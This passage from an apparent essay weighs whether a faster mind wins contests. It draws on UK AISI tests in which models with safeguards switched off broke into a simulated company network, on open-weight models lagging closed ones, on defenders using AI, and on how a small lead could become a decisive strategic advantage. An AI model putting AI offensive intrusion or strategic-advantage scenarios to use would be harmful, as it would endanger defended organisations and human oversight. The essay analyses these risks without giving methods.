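A modest difference in speed can decide a contest. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra can both do the task, and the newer model is less than three times as fast as the older one. If the defenders restored the whole network to a safe state every 24 hours, an attacker would have to start again each time. GPT-6.2 Astra would then finish in time in at least half its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in at most half.

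GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret because, like the zeros on Erdős's conjectures, they don't show whether the model needed a little more time or would never have succeeded. Some evidence suggests that the newer models differ from Sol in more than speed. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI saw both Astra models carry out "original and experimental security research", which it hadn't seen in earlier tests. But attackers may not need original research. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to increase the "speed, scale and efficiency" of hostile actors (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026).

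The December test was still easier than a real attack in some respects. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no person or AI system responded to the intrusion, and a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh warned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. Breaking into one simulated company is also far from world domination.

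### Rivals with machines of their own

A superior mind's rivals can use tools more powerful than pencil and paper. In a two-week exercise, staff at AISI used several advanced models to look for weaknesses in a test version of the institute's own computing platform. They found and fixed several, including one that nobody had noticed before. The staff didn't need to match the models' abilities because they were using their indirect reach, which counts as much as direct reach in a contest if the tools are ready in time.

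The relevant comparison is therefore between the two sides with all their equipment. If both have similar machines, the gap between an unaided person and a machine is little help in predicting who will win. How far one side's machines are behind the other's matters more.

AISI has measured one such gap for network attacks. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, models that anyone can download and run are about four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with AISI's 2025 estimate of six to ten months. The institute sees this as time for defenders to prepare, because they can use the best closed models before everyone else has anything as good. Here the delay favours the defenders, as long as they can finish preparing in time.

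Defenders can still lose the benefit of a good machine by acting slowly on what it finds. Haigh advised organisations to deal with weaknesses within hours, not days. If a real attack took as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, an organisation that needed three days to fix a known fault would give an attacker time for four attempts in a row.

How much a lag of a few months matters also depends on how fast the leader is improving. Suppose two projects each go through the speed explosion Chalmers describes, and the second starts four months after the first. For three and a half years, the first project's machines are never more than twice as fast as the second's. But by the time the first project completes its tenth doubling, the second has completed only three, and the first project's machines are 128 times as fast. A four-month lead that made little difference at the start could then be enough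 for a decisive strategic advantage.

Manufacturing time would limit how far the second project could fall behind. If every doubling also requires six months of manufacturing, a project that is four months behind can never be more than one doubling behind, so its machines are always at least half as fast as the leader's. A delay that holds back a superior mind also gives its rivals time to respond. The second project would lose this protection if the leader found a way to run faster on the chips it already had. Chalmers himself thinks the main obstacle to building human-level AI is finding the right algorithms, which require no manufacturing.

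### Work without a deadline

Time limits matter least in slow science, where a correct answer is usually still correct a century later. Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915, 56 years after astronomers noticed the problem. If physicists had needed until 2015, the explanation would have been just as good. They would have gone without it for another hundred years, but no rival could have taken it from them.

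The reduction argument is closer to the truth here, because a mind that needs much longer can still get the same result. It may also need less extra time than its slower thinking suggests, since much of the work is experiment and observation, which a faster mind also has to wait for. But the slower mind still has to be capable of finding the explanation, and extra time alone doesn't guarantee that.

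Research can have a deadline even without a rival. A cure that arrives in fifty years won't help people who are dying of the disease now. Research can also become a contest after it has begun. When chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in 1938, there was no urgent need to understand it. Within a few years, governments at war were trying to use it to build a bomb, and a physicist who needed until 1960 to understand it could not have helped them.
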